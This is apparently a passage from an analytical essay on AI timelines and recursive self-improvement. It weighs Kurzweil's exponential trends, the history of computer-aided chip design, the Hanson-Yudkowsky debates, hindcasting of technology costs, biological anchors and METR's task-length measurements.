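Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), changes the evidence more than the argument. It extends the record of computing power per dollar to the chips that run modern AI, and it treats large language models as a sign that the forecasts are on schedule. It keeps the same dates, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a skeptical account, gives as 2029 for AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the singularity. That account objects that Kurzweil presents an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

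The newer chips also allow a check of the second exponential. The 2001 formula implies that computing power per dollar now doubles about every 11 months. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 21 months for AI chips since 2023, slower than the one year Kurzweil reported for 2000. A few years of data on one kind of chip cannot settle the shape of a curve that covers more than a century. But spending on computing has risen sharply in the same years, and according to the model that should have shortened the doubling time.

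## The view that the trend already contains the self-improvement

Kurzweil expects AI that designs chips to keep computing on its existing curve. Others expect the same without relying on his equations. They argue that computers have helped to make better computers for so long that the measured doubling time already includes the benefit. If they are right, AI that designs chips continues an old practice, and adding its effect to the trend would count it twice.

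### How chip design came to depend on computers

When Moore mentioned design automation in 1965, engineers already had a conference on it, dating to 1964 according to IEEE's *Design automation*. By 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, James Koford and colleagues at IBM were drawing circuits on a screen. A program checked the drawings for errors and converted them into mask patterns, the stencils for printing a circuit onto silicon. Koford then moved to Fairchild and helped apply the method to integrated circuits.

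*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes how computers took over design work at the company, one task at a time. In the 1970s, software stored and checked the layout, the pattern of shapes in each layer of a chip, because layouts had become too complicated to keep on paper. Engineers still designed the circuits mostly by hand, and could simulate no more than a few hundred transistors at once. For the 80286 processor of 1982, which had 134,000 transistors, engineers first wrote a program that behaved as the chip should. They translated it by hand into a circuit diagram, then used a simulator to compare the two, signal by signal, at every tick of the clock. They didn't find most of the circuits that were too slow until they had a finished chip to test.

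For the 80386, released in 1985, software took over much of the translation. It worked out most of the control logic and arranged the components by simulated annealing, a method that tries random rearrangements and accepts fewer of those that make the layout worse as it runs. The next processor, the 486, had more than four times as many transistors. Intel doubted that it could find, train and manage a much larger team, so its engineers set out to make software produce the layout directly from a description of what the chip should do. The team grew to about 100 people, which works out to 12,000 transistors per person, five times the number in Intel's first microprocessor.

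Gelsinger and colleagues point out that Intel could not have kept up by hiring an exponentially growing number of designers. Whenever a task became too laborious, engineers wrote a tool for it and moved on to the next. The transistor counts that Gelsinger and colleagues list, from 2,300 in 1971 to 3.1 million in 1993, doubled every 25 months on average. Better computers ran better design tools, which helped produce better computers, but the doubling time did not get shorter. The Computer History Museum says that the tools of the 1980s let design productivity "keep pace" with the growing complexity of chips, which fits a loop that keeps growth steady without speeding it up.

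### People and machines as one system

Tim Tyler, a programmer, argued in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that Good's explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own workings, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that people and their machines together already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. The networks of people and machines that design processors have improved, even though the brains of individual engineers have not.

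Tyler therefore expects no sudden speed-up when technology starts improving itself without people. Software already translates high-level programming languages into machine code, reorganizes programs and detects errors. He expects people to review the results less often as it takes over more of the work. Tyler makes a similar prediction about companies. He regards them as self-improving systems with one part that is hard to upgrade, the human brain, and thinks they can replace those brains one at a time.

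But progress can speed up abruptly even if people leave the work gradually. Suppose machines do their share of the work almost instantly, so that the human share sets the pace, and automation reduces that share by five percentage points a year. After ten years, people do half the work and it goes twice as fast. The next doubling takes five years. Between years 18 and 19, the human share falls from 10% to 5% and the pace doubles again. A year later, only computing time, factories and experiments limit the pace. For the pace to double at regular intervals, the human share would have to halve at regular intervals, and Tyler gives no reason to expect that.

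### Computers from ten years later

In 2008, Yudkowsky summarized Tyler's position as the claim that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that he had never said those words but was happy to defend the idea.

Yudkowsky tested the idea with his thought experiment, guessing that computers from ten years earlier or later would change an 18-month doubling time by only about a month. A loop that weak could not be the main cause of exponential growth. He suggested that customers might instead value each doubling about equally, in which case Intel would spend just enough to achieve a certain percentage improvement.

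Some commenters objected that engineers could not design modern chips on old machines. The best-informed was Jed, the former Intel engineer, who had spent two years in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes. He thought progress was nearly proportional to computing power. The slowest chain of circuits limits a chip's speed, and engineers find such chains by simulating the physics. The better the simulation, the less margin for error they have to leave. Intel could not make up for slower computers by linking many of them together, because few programmers knew how to make the simulations run well on many processors. With hundreds of times less computing power, he wrote, Intel would have to be extremely conservative, and new designs would appear much more slowly. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation.

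This answers the backward half of the test fairly well, since old computers would have slowed chip design badly. The forward half is different, because engineers may be unable to work without a tool and still not work much faster with more of it. Jed estimated that computers from ten years later would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, but he assumed no improvement in manufacturing processes, and so no increase in the number of transistors on a chip.

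Tyler thought the test was too narrow. He argued that new chips have only a small direct effect on work inside Intel, but they also help the people who write Intel's software tools and those who make the other parts of its computers. Taking new computers away from Intel alone would leave those benefits in place. The objection is fair, and it makes the test much harder to answer, because a full version would have to take new computers away from everyone.

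The steadiness of the curve gives some evidence about the loop as a whole. Let s be computing power, and suppose that the rate at which ln s grows is proportional to s^b:

d(ln s)/dt = k s^b.

The exponent b measures how strongly better computers speed up progress if the work doesn't get harder. Computers that double in power every 18 months become about 100 times as powerful in ten years, so each answer to Yudkowsky's question implies a value of b.

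| Effect of computers 100 times as powerful | b | What happens to an 18-month doubling time if the work gets no harder |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 6% faster, Yudkowsky's guess | 0.012 | Falls to about 14 months after 40 years |
| Progress twice as fast | 0.15 | Reaches zero after about 14 years |
| Progress 100 times as fast | 1 | Reaches zero after about 2 years |

The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years for decades, with no lasting acceleration. So either computers did little to speed up progress, as Yudkowsky guessed, or the work got harder about as fast as the tools improved. For chip design, Jed's experience supports the second explanation. He recalled that design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, and that the added complexity used up the additional computing power.

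Tyler is therefore right that the curve already includes the help engineers get from computers. But it also includes the rising difficulty that offset that help while people still did an essential part of the work. The record doesn't show what would happen if AI did that part too.

### Hanson on loops that do not speed up growth

Hanson made a broader objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that develops a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. The company keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end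 quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought. Engelbart led a team that built tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few people have foreseen a technology so well. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders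 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, since better tools did not make his engineers much faster at producing the next ones. Engelbart, he wrote, "wasn't running on his own chips". The difference matters because Engelbart's tools helped people think, while Yudkowsky is concerned with machines that do the thinking. Engelbart's project is evidence against expecting a small team to take off because it has better software. It is weaker evidence about AIs that do research, and a single project that lost its funding can't show much either way.

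Hanson also compared forecasts of an AI explosion to the "hockey-stick" charts in business plans, in which sales stay low for a while and then shoot up. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI improving itself would either stall or take off, because progress at a human pace would require an unlikely balance. Hanson imagined a company using the same reasoning to attract investors. Nearly all of its many models of demand show either very slow or very fast growth, so the company argues that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth makes it a great investment. Investors rightly doubt such plans, because very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many models predict it.

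Economies are full of loops like the one Yudkowsky described. Larger populations produce more inventors. Cheaper transport allows larger markets and more specialized industries, including industries that improve transport. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did grow enormously, so no universal law rules out such growth. He attributed much of the diminishing returns in human economies to bad incentives, unwieldy organizations and regulation, which would not affect a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest improvements first. This reply seems strong, since I would expect an AI to do the same, but the AI could still get better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

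Hanson expects the growth rate to change eventually. Past acceleration came mostly in three sudden jumps, so he would look for another, and he expects it to spread across the world instead of staying inside one project. He disagrees with Tyler about whether a jump is coming, and with Yudkowsky mainly about where it would happen and what would cause it.

### Exponential growth without an explosion

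Ed Felten, the computer scientist who made the savings account comparison on the CITP blog, doubts that even fast exponential growth deserves to be called an explosion. By his estimate, computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without changing the basic nature of human life. He argues that people have to turn computing into things they care about, such as better health, and that each doubling adds only a little to them. Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth from a chain reaction, which makes Moore's law an explosion by definition, so part of their disagreement is only about what the word means.

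Felten also suggests that the growth of machine intelligence might be slower than exponential. Suppose a machine's progress in designing better machines is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = log I.

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. From T = 1,000 to T = 2,000, it would increase about 2.2-fold. Yudkowsky had listed the same equation in 2008 among loops that need not run away, so he and Felten agree on the mathematics but disagree about the returns. Felten finds such steeply diminishing returns plausible because of complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He does not claim to know that machine design works this way, but he thinks people who predict an explosion have to show that it does not.

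Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, considered computers that design computers in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report to which Moore also contributed. He thought such a machine might speed up progress for a while, but that engineers would reach the same end point somewhat sooner because there are limits to how large and fast computers can get. Those limits rule out unlimited growth, but "somewhat sooner" could still mean a drastic change in pace. If 100 doublings remain, they would take two centuries at one every two years, but just over eight years at one a month. Hawkins also expected slow progress for a separate reason, because intelligent machines would need training in each field of knowledge.

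### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that research gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In their view, software with human intelligence would require a deep understanding of cognition, and that understanding advances irregularly, with no sign of an exponential trend like Moore's law. They thought the singularity would come far later than 2045, the date Kurzweil gave.

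AI Impacts' step-by-step analysis, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves say progress on all three is too slow. But as AI Impacts points out, they measure neither how fast progress is nor how much is still needed, so their argument can't show that any route will take longer than 34 years.

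Kurzweil replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title Allen was parodying. He had already addressed the brain's complexity in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes without its repetitions, which makes the design about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. That limits the description's length, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. A genome also needs a living cell to read it, and a brain needs years of experience.

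Since 2011, AI has advanced mostly through large neural networks trained on data. Their abilities grew without the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary or the detailed copying of the brain that Kurzweil expected. This weakens Allen and Greaves's reason for a late date more than the brake itself, which could just as well slow research on neural networks. But such a brake doesn't have to stop growth. Chip design also became more complicated and specialized with every generation, and the doublings continued because engineers kept improving their tools.

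### Gradual takeoff

Someone can expect growth to speed up enormously without expecting a sudden break. The standard version of this view comes from a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. At about 3% a year, doubling takes roughly 23 years.

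His main reason is that somebody will build AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anybody builds AI that is extremely good at it. Many companies will have an incentive to use the weaker version, so it should already have large effects across the economy by the time the stronger one exists. This scenario is "slow" only in a relative sense, because self-improvement still matters a great deal and anyone who simply extended the old trend would be badly wrong. But people would have some years of visible acceleration as a warning.

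Economic history gives this view a better basis than Moore's law does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. One explanation for both facts is that, for most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended with the demographic transition, when richer societies began to have fewer children and additional output no longer produced additional researchers. If AI can do research, more output can again produce more researchers, and the loop could restart.

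This is also an answer to Tyler. A trend contains only the feedback that operated while people were measuring it, and throughout the history of Moore's law, better chips could not produce more engineers. However, *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the rapid growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new mode of growth. Christiano's scenario fits continuous acceleration better, while Hanson's jumps fit a new mode of growth.

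More recent writing has kept Tyler's claim but dropped much of his confidence that nothing will change. *Examples of AI increasing AI progress* says that recursive self-improvement "is already here", but acknowledges that it still depends on people. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes networks of AI tools that remove obstacles from research, with no single system rewriting itself, and expects them to automate research step by step. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has not happened yet, although Anthropic reports that AI is already speeding up its work.

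Economists argue about something similar when they estimate how much past growth came from automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey calls one such model a very reasonable account of the past but doubts it will change the optimists' forecasts. He suggests updating it to allow for innovation aimed at the tasks that hold growth back, and for AI that improves itself.

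Christiano's warning period also depends on AI progress showing up in economic output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress, but economic growth far below 30% a year, the lowest of the explosive rates Davidson considers. If that is right, AI could be rapidly redesigning itself before the world economy has doubled within any four-year period.

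## How well extrapolated doublings have forecast

People usually predict when machine intelligence will arrive by extending a curve, whatever they believe causes the doubling. Researchers can test how reliable this method is by hindcasting, which means using the early part of an old data series to forecast the rest and then measuring the error. Such forecasts of a technology's cost are fairly good over a decade or so. Predicted dates for AI have been much less reliable, mostly because they also depend on how much computing power intelligence requires, which no one can work out from hardware trends.

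### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, beer and solar power, from records that ran for 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas. One has cost falling exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt).

They call this Moore's law, though it concerns cost and Moore counted components. Another is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

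cost = B × x^(−w).

Each doubling of x then lowers the cost by the same percentage, and the usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the exponential formula was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Moore's law, which predicts cost from time, and Wright's law, which predicts it from total production, forecast about equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, and a graph can't show whether time or production is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other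 usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Yudkowsky's choice between calendar time and researchers' time raised the same problem. The two laws agree only while production grows at its old rate. A cost curve that has held for decades may therefore continue only if sales keep growing.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the cost does not return to its old trend line after a bad year. For a forecast τ years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is roughly

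K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the drift. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, which takes the forecast further off every year.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. They added a correction for this.

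Their figures for the transistor can serve as an example. Over 38 years of data, the logarithm of its cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, which means the cost halved about every 17 months, and K was 0.24. Ten years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of

0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) ≈ 0.86.

The correction raises this to 1.15. About 95% of outcomes should lie within 2.25 (1.96 times 1.15), a factor of 9.5 in either direction.

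| Years ahead | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | 95% range | Same error in years of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 to 53 | 3 |
| 10 | 150 | 16 to 1,400 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 630 to 770,000 | 7 |

The ranges are wide, but transistors got cheaper so quickly that even a large error in the predicted cost means an error of only a few years in timing. That is accurate enough for someone who wants to know roughly when a certain amount of computing will become affordable.

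The forecast would still have failed after 2014. By the estimates of Or-Bach and Google, the cost of a transistor has been about flat since the 28-nanometre generation. Under this model, ten flat years are more than four typical errors from the central forecast, so they should practically never happen. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break but argue that breaks are too small and rare to ruin forecasting in general, which doesn't help anyone whose plans depend on a technology whose trend does break.

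Forecasts of the number of transistors on a chip were more accurate than forecasts of cost over some of the same years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the predicted range. Extrapolating from 2014 worked for transistor counts but not for cost, although many people called both trends Moore's law.

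These tests also favour technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the evidence of improvement was too weak. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The results show how well an established improvement tends to continue, but they don't measure how often a hoped-for improvement begins. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In a comparison of six energy technologies that the review also covers, every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

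### The industry roadmap

Moore's law had an advantage over forecasts for beer and aluminum because the chip industry turned it into a schedule. In the early 1990s, American chipmakers began publishing a joint roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. It listed how small chip features should be over the next 15 years or so, and what the machines and materials for making them would have to achieve. It marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet.

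Suppliers needed such a schedule because each advance depends on others. A finer lithography machine is useless until other companies have the masks and chemicals it needs, and a supplier that is ready two years early has spent its money too soon. With a shared date, hundreds of companies could aim at the same generation of chips.

Competition had already begun to hold companies to the expected pace. Companies that fell behind lost their customers, and trying to jump ahead carried the same risk. Around 1980, most American makers of memory chips delayed their 64-kilobit chips by trying to include innovations meant for the following generation. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier, and took most of it.

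The roadmap therefore helped the forecast come true, which makes Moore's law a poor guide to how well forecasts do without such help. But planning can't be the only cause of such trends. Kurzweil pointed out that computing became cheaper long before there was a chip industry, and most of the technologies in the hindcasting studies improved exponentially without any comparable roadmap. Clock speeds also stopped rising, despite the planning, once the heat became unmanageable.

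Chipmakers could plan the next doubling because they could divide it into engineering problems and measure whether they had solved each one. Nobody could write a similar schedule for human-level AI in 1990, since nobody knew which problems had to be solved. Companies can still plan to buy more computing power. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping one chart of AI progress rising. That spending helps fulfil forecasts of computing power, but it is harder to schedule what the resulting models will be able to do.

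### Dates for AI that relied on hardware

A forecaster who dates AI from hardware needs C₀, the computing power that a given sum buys today, C, the computing power that intelligence requires, and T, the doubling time. The wait is then

T × log₂(C / C₀).

Forecasters can check T by hindcasting. They usually find C by estimating how much computing the brain does. The disagreement at Vinge's 1992 workshop showed that different estimates can put the forecast dates decades apart. Even with the right C, the formula gives only the year when the hardware will be available, and someone still has to write the software.

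| Forecast | Hardware part | How the hardware turned out | AI part | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Price of computing halves every four years | Fell considerably faster | Human-level problem solving in science between the mid-1990s and about 2050 | Still within the range |
| Vinge, 1993 | Largest computers match the brain in 10 to 40 years | Happened, by Moravec's estimate of the brain | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
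| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Speed doubles every two years | True of parallel computing, but clock speeds stalled | Singularity by 2021 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain in the 2020s | About right, by his estimate of the brain | AI improves in step with hardware | Broadly right, but the best AI needs far more than a cheap machine |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain by 2023 | About 200 times too optimistic, by his estimate of the brain | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |

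Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts show how much depends on C. In a 1998 article, Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil's 2001 essay put the figure at 2 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's latest figure for AI chips, 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, equals about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second for $1,000. That is almost exactly what Moravec expected for the 2020s, and about 200 times less than Kurzweil expected for 2023.

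Kurzweil's date for AI nevertheless looks much better now than it did when he announced it, even though the hardware part of his forecast failed. By late 2026, AI was completing many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and it was speeding up research at the companies that build it. If AI reaches human level by 2029, it will have done so with far less computing per dollar than he thought necessary, so meeting the date would not confirm his method.

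Solomonoff relied least on hardware in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. He thought it depended on a general theory of problem solving, which would most likely take 2 to 25 years to develop. He allowed another 5 to 10 years for machines that could work usefully on improving themselves and read almost any English text, then a few more for human-level problem solving. His estimate puts the last step no later than the mid-2020s. The evidence in 1985 was discouraging, because the programs General Problem Solver and Eurisko had both failed to improve their own methods.

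His dates have held up well, but events did not happen in the order he predicted. Machines learned to read English and help with AI research without the general theory he expected to come first. The full range of dates in the table also spans more than half a century, so the events were likely to fall within it.

Vinge took more of a risk by naming calendar years that people could check. He did so because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for 30 years. Vinge's range ends four years from now. Yudkowsky's forecast for 2021 failed even though computing was still getting cheaper at roughly the rate he had assumed, making it the clearest example of a good hardware forecast accompanying a bad AI forecast.

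### Biological anchors

The most elaborate attempt to estimate C is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, rather than how fast a computer must run to match a brain. The report uses several "biological anchors". The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest is the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between are estimates for training neural networks that use about as much computing as the brain. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending. The resulting median date for such an AI was about 2050.

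The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings. At one doubling every two years, hardware alone would take more than a century to cover that range. Better algorithms and larger budgets shorten that time, but the choice of anchor still matters far more than any likely error in the doubling time.

Yudkowsky attacked the method of Cotra's report in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI must arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also saw the report as the latest in a series of similar failures, going back to a 1988 estimate by Moravec that pointed to 2010. Cotra's report allowed for uncertainty by spreading its probability over many decades,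 but a wide spread doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that the anchors are irrelevant.

So far, events favour Yudkowsky. Companies trained the models of 2026 with computation much closer to the lowest anchor than to the highest, and those models already do a good deal of AI research. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in 2026 after joining the evaluation group METR, Cotra reported that forecasts for software engineering made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The earlier median of 2050 could still turn out to be right, but few people who follow the field closely would now defend it.

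### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, maintains the curve that has largely replaced Moore's law in these arguments. It avoids the guess about the brain, because it measures what AI can do. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and calculated how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. They assumed a curve of the form

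chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h the chance is one half, so they call h the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It may finish them in minutes.

When METR published the trend in March 2025, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains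 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Cheaper chips can account for only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every 21 months, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold in that time. The rest has to come from higher spending and better methods, neither of which has a track record as long as that of Moore's law.

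The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The revised test in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

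A horizon estimate can change greatly with the assumptions behind it. Because people also fail at long tasks, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate falls below the human rate. The figure in the title, for Claude Opus 4.5, is more than 800,000 years. It drops to 36 minutes if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The estimated date for models to match people moves much less, from early to late 2026.

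Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Moore's law doesn't have this problem because its unit, the component, is the same at every point on the curve.

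It is unclear how well the test represents real work, because METR chose tasks that a program can score automatically, and such tasks are also the easiest to train AI on. Newsroom America reports that METR's newer tests include designing evaluations of AI, which requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

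*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares METR's task-length trend with data from inside AI companies. On employees' real tasks, models had an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes of task length at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations of the trend implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

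Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap would also delay the forecast dates only slightly, since a factor of 40 is about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace. The essay's stronger evidence is that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, dates based on METR's trend are too early.

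### A doubling time that shrinks

Some forecasts assume that the doublings will speed up. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The calculations behind it gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes about 10% less time than the one before.

The doubling times form a geometric series, as in the argument about speed. If the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, infinitely many doublings take only T/s. With T at four months and s at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table shows the time until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours, at 80% reliability. One column starts from 4 hours, the essay's figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's test in early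 2026, and the other starts from OpenAI's 16 minutes.

| Assumption | Starting from 4 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 7 months | 63 months | 90 months |
| Constant doubling time of 4 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 24 months | 30 months |
| 4 months, each doubling 15% shorter | 20 months | 23 months |

With a constant four-month doubling time, starting from the lower figure for what AI can do today delays the predicted date by more than a year. If each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, the delay is only about three months. A forecast that assumes shrinking doubling times therefore hardly depends on current ability, and depends almost entirely on the evidence that doubling times will keep shrinking.

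One argument that the curve will bend upward is that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve must become vertical somewhere. Another is that long projects reuse the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a year-long one, so the later doublings may require less new ability than the early ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't show when the curve will bend.

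Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, and this has started to happen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of help from its own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. But according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too optimistic about the length of real tasks AI can handle. Both can be true, since AI that handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if it does very many of them.

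The last argument is that the measured doubling time has already shortened. By Lee's figures, it averaged about 6 months between GPT-4 and o1, under 4 months between o1 and GPT-5, and 3 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fithian's result makes this speedup more impressive, because most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. But given the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone, the 3-month figure could be anything from 1.3 to 8 months.

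METR found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. This is evidence against the view that the speed-up was already under way by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a hyperbola can look like an exponential until shortly before it bends, as in Moravec's equations, and AI was contributing much less to research at the time.

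A one-time change can also speed up a trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Companies had spent little on this before, so they could increase spending very quickly. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and can grow only as fast as the budget does. The doubling time would then rise partway back to its earlier level.

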